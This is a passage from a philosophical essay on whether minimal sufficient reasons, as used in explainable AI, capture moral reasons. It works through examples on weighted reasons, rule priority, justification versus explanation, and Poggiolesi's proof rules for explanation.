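Dancy uses the distinction to defend holism, the view that a fact can count in favour of an act in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it, but perhaps not if it is also offensive. Minimal sufficient reasons can accommodate this, because "funny" can appear with "not offensive" in a reason for one verdict and with "offensive" in a reason for the opposite verdict.

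Minimal sufficient reasons fit less well with Dancy's more radical doubts about whether there are moral principles at all, since each reason implies an exceptionless rule. The philosopher Richard Holton suggests a more careful way to state such rules. He reads "lying is wrong" as saying that an act is wrong if it is a lie and "that's it", where "that's it" rules out any other principle that would override this one. A minimal sufficient reason depends on a similar clause, because it assumes that nothing outside the model's list of features makes a difference. This is true of the model by construction, but someone who applies the reason to a real act has to check it.

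### How much each fact weighs

Many philosophers think of moral reasons as having weights. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, illustrate this with a piece of cake. Your mother gave it to you and made you promise to eat it, but your hungry niece is sitting next to you. You can only eat the cake or give it to her. Five facts bear on the choice:

| Fact | Effect | Weight |
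|---|---|---|
| You promised to eat it | for eating | 2 |
| You would enjoy it | for eating | 2 |
| Your niece is hungry | for giving | 3 |
| She would enjoy it | for giving | 2 |
| She stole a toy earlier today | against giving | 3 |

The simplest way to weigh these is to count a reason against giving as a reason for eating. Eating then wins by 7 to 5. To guarantee this verdict, a sufficient reason must outweigh both facts on the other side, so it needs more than 5 points. No two of the facts in favour of eating total more than 5, so the only minimal sufficient reason is {promise, your enjoyment, theft}.

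This reason contains no weights, so it doesn't show that the theft counted for more than the promise. It also leaves out the niece's hunger, which matters as much as anything else in the case. Most people would want an explanation to mention it, perhaps by saying that you should eat the cake although she is hungry.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* distinguishes contributory moral principles from absolute ones. A contributory principle identifies something that counts for or against an act, whatever the final verdict, so two of them can favor opposite verdicts on the same act. An absolute principle settles the verdict, so two of them can't both be true if they conflict in a possible case. A minimal sufficient reason works like an absolute principle, so it doesn't show the conflicting considerations that were weighed to reach the verdict.

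Some of this information appears in the reasons for other cases. If the niece had not stolen the toy, giving her the cake would win by 5 to 4, and the only minimal sufficient reason would be {her hunger, her enjoyment, no theft}. Someone who compares the two cases can see that her hunger mattered in the original case too.

The same is true when a system ranks its rules instead of giving them numbers, as the philosopher John Horty proposes. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) applies Horty's theory to an agent that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. One rule requires the agent to wait if someone is on the bridge, because crossing would push that person into the water. Another rule, which has priority, requires it to rescue anyone who is drowning.

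Suppose the agent can reach a drowning person only by crossing a bridge, and someone is standing on the bridge. The agent goes to the rescue, even though it will push that person off. The minimal sufficient reason for this verdict is {someone is drowning}, which omits the person on the bridge. When nobody is drowning and the agent waits, the reason is {someone is on the bridge, nobody is drowning}. Together, the two reasons show that rescuing takes priority over waiting, because the duty to wait depends on whether anyone is drowning, but the duty to rescue doesn't depend on whether anyone is on the bridge.

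A complete list of reasons for one verdict can also show how features rank by weight. In the model of wrongdoing, replacing rudeness with deception in {harm, rudeness} gives another sufficient reason, but replacing deception with rudeness in {deception, broken promise} doesn't, because the total falls to 3. Deception must therefore weigh more than rudeness.

The list can't show how much more one consideration counts than another. Suppose we change the weights to 5 for harm, 3 each for deception and a broken promise and 1 for rudeness, and raise the threshold to 6. Harm now counts for five times as much as rudeness instead of three times, but the verdict on every one of the sixteen cases is the same. The exact weights are therefore part of how the model works, but changing them needn't change what it decides. Alcaraz and colleagues estimate weights from cases with known verdicts, using a genetic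 algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions. Very different weights may fit the same cases equally well, so we shouldn't read too much into a particular number.

Weights can also mislead because considerations interact. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with one who finds the boy unconscious in a filling bath and lets him drown. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels argued that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. Shelly Kagan calls this kind of inference the additive fallacy, because a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may make a difference in another. Minimal sufficient reasons don't assume that each fact contributes equally in every case, so they can describe rules such as the one about the two colleagues' bonuses.

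### Explaining a verdict and defending it

So far we have assumed that the model's verdicts are right. If a verdict is wrong, accurately explaining why the model reached it doesn't justify it. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) explain this by distinguishing motivating reasons, which explain why someone acted, from normative reasons, which justify the act. They imagine a man, John, who fears he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it. His reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

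Babic and colleagues make the same point about algorithms. They imagine a simple, otherwise fair system for allocating donated organs in which driving a red sports car reduces a patient's chance of fair treatment by a tenth. Anyone who understood this system perfectly would trust it less. Understanding isn't necessary for trust either, since people have relied on paracetamol for decades although nobody fully knows how it works. They conclude that people affected by automated decisions need a justification more than an explanation, and that we can trust a reliable model if its decisions are justifiable, even if nobody can explain them.

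A minimal sufficient reason doesn't record what led the model to its verdict, so it isn't a motivating reason. It also doesn't show that the verdict is right, so it isn't a normative reason either. One of Babic and colleagues' main complaints about LIME and SHAP is that these methods explain a complex model with a simpler one that matches it only near a particular case. Minimal sufficient reasons avoid this complaint because the proof that a reason is sufficient is about the model itself.

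Justifying a decision may also require this sort of information. Babic and colleagues describe a queue for kidneys. The first 50 patients are white, in their fifties and in poor health. The next 50 are Black, in their twenties and in good health. One of them, Tom, is 57th and wants to know why. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how his place could be justifiable. They also accept that we might forbid any use of race in such decisions, whatever the consequences.

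But we can't tell from the queue alone whether the system broke that rule. Sorting the patients by race, age or how ill they were would have put the two groups in the same places. To find out, we need to know whether Tom would have ranked higher if he had been white but otherwise the same, which is a question about contrastive reasons. The answer would show what the hospital has to justify, although it wouldn't itself justify Tom's place in the queue.

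Some decisions can be justified without a sufficient reason of this kind. Babic and colleagues suggest that a lottery might be a fair way to distribute scarce vaccines in an emergency. Under a lottery, no set of facts about a patient would guarantee a dose. Other justifications depend on the overall pattern of decisions, such as how many patients of each race receive treatment, and a reason for one patient's verdict can't include that pattern.

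For artificial agents, Baum and colleagues distinguish internal from external justification. An action is internally justified if the reasons the agent has support it, and externally justified if the reasons that actually exist support it. If the agent's rules are explicit, a minimal sufficient reason can help establish internal justification, but external justification depends on whether the rules are right.

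### The wrong kind of reason

A verdict can be correct and justified and still come with the wrong kind of reason. In *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, Stocker (1976) asks you to imagine that you are in hospital, recovering from a long illness, when Smith comes to visit. You tell him what a good friend he is. He replies that he was only doing his duty, and you realise that he means it. He came because he thought a visit would do the most good, not because of you. Stocker objects that modern ethical theories separate what we value from what motivates us. If we acted only for the reasons they supply, we would lose goods such as friendship.

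A system like HERA could produce Smith's answer. Under a utilitarian principle, it might recommend the visit because the visit will cheer you up and this is good. One reply is that a reason for a verdict need not be anyone's motive. The system can correctly explain why the visit is right even if Smith goes because he likes you.

The choice of features also matters, because a model that includes facts such as "a friend is ill" and "the friend would welcome a visit" will produce reasons closer to what a good friend would have in mind. This meets only part of Stocker's objection, however. A sufficient reason guarantees the same verdict wherever the same facts hold, so it would apply equally to any other sick friend, while a real friend comes to see you in particular. A minimal sufficient reason is therefore better suited to checking a decision than to telling people why they should care about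 someone.

### When the listener doesn't know the principle

Möllney's program gave the passengers' deaths as a reason not to leave the hijacked plane alone. That reason makes sense only to someone who knows the principle the program used. Is such a reason incomplete, or just hard to follow?

Whether a minimal sufficient reason shows what matters morally depends on whether principles help to make acts right or wrong, which philosophers dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view, held by Gideon Rosen and David Enoch, on which they do, just as an act is illegal partly because of what the person did and partly because of the law. If so, a list of facts about the case is only part of the explanation. Selim Berker argues instead that the facts alone make an act wrong, and that a principle only tells us which facts those are. In that case, the list can be complete even if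 the listener doesn't understand it.

Particularists go further and deny that there has to be a principle behind the reason. They think "that is stealing, and therefore you should not do it" gives a reason without relying on an unspoken premise that stealing is wrong. This seems plausible for stealing because most listeners already understand how it can make an act wrong. But few people would see how the passengers' deaths could count against leaving the plane alone when shooting it down would kill them too.

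In practice, an explanation should also state the principle, whichever philosopher is right. This is easy for HERA, whose principles are explicit formulas. A program could treat the principle as another feature of the case, so that the reason for forbidding someone to pull the lever would be {do-no-harm principle, pulling causes the death, the death is bad}. A listener could then see that the verdict might be different under another principle.

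A neural network has no stated principle to add to its minimal sufficient reason. The reason implies a rule, such as "this model condemns every act that harms and deceives", but the rule doesn't explain why those features should matter. Also, if Strandberg is right that we leave out what our listeners already assume, the same minimal sufficient reason can be too long for one listener and too short for another, so whoever presents it still has to adapt it to the audience.

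### Explanations as proofs

A result in philosophical logic suggests that logic-based reasons and moral explanations are more closely connected than the objections so far imply. Francesca Poggiolesi works in a tradition, including Aristotle, Leibniz, Bolzano and Frege, that treats some proofs as explanations because they show why a conclusion is true as well as that it is true. Poggiolesi formulated rules for such proofs, and an adapted version of these rules produces exactly the sufficient reasons that Darwiche and Hirth define.

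The main rules concern "and" and "or":

- "A and B" is true because A is true and B is true.
- If A and B are both true, "A or B" is true because of both.
- If only A is true, "A or B" is true because of A, on the condition that B is false.

Suppose Jane's sister has a daughter and her brother has no daughters. Jane has a niece because her sister has a daughter. The fact about her brother is a condition for this being the whole reason, not part of the reason, because if he had a daughter, that would be a further reason why Jane has a niece.

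Ordinary rules of proof take a formula apart from the outside, but Poggiolesi's can also apply deep inside it. To see why this matters, take a new model that condemns an act if it is harmful and deceptive, or if it breaks a promise without deception:

(H ∧ D) ∨ (P ∧ ¬D)

Suppose an act does harm, deceives someone and breaks a promise. Both {harm, deception} and {harm, broken promise} are sufficient for the verdict, even though only the first bracket is true. {Harm, broken promise} is sufficient because a harmful, promise-breaking act makes the first bracket true if it is deceptive and the second true if it isn't.

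The procedure finds both reasons by starting with the innermost connectives, which here are the two uses of "and". Splitting them leaves four simpler statements, all of which have to be true:

| Statement | What makes it true in this case |
|---|---|
| H ∨ P | harm, or the broken promise |
| D ∨ P | deception, or the broken promise |
| H ∨ ¬D | harm, since "no deception" is false |
| D ∨ ¬D | nothing, since it is always true |

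The procedure then forms every combination that takes one entry from each row, and discards any that contains a smaller one. This leaves {harm, deception} and {harm, broken promise}. The theorem shows that, for every model we can write as a formula with yes-or-no features, the procedure returns all the minimal sufficient reasons for the verdict and nothing else.

A theory of explanation from philosophy leads to the same sets as a method from computer science, which is encouraging, but part of the agreement comes from how the procedure uses the rules. When H and P are both true, Poggiolesi's rule makes them jointly the reason for "H or P". The procedure instead records them as two alternatives and later removes the larger combinations, which is what makes the reasons minimal. The rules themselves are closer to the complete reason, which includes everything that contributes.

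Other philosophical theories of explanation don't lead to the same result. For instance, Kit Fine's logic of explanation lacks the features that allow Poggiolesi's rules to find every sufficient reason. The example gives some reason to prefer these other theories. In the new model, a broken promise counts only if there is no deception, and this act was deceptive. Many people would therefore say that the broken promise had nothing to do with why the act was wrong. {Harm, broken promise} guarantees the verdict, but it is doubtful whether it explains the verdict.

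The theorem doesn't restore Dancy's distinction either. Poggiolesi separates reasons from conditions, but uses "condition" to mean an alternative that turned out to be false, like a daughter of Jane's brother. In the promise example, "I am able to do it" is true, and the model joins it to "I promised" with "and", so the rules count both as reasons.

The rules also explain only why the formula is true of a case, not why it is the right formula for judging acts. If a model condemned everything people do on Tuesdays, the same procedure would correctly give "it was a Tuesday" as the reason.
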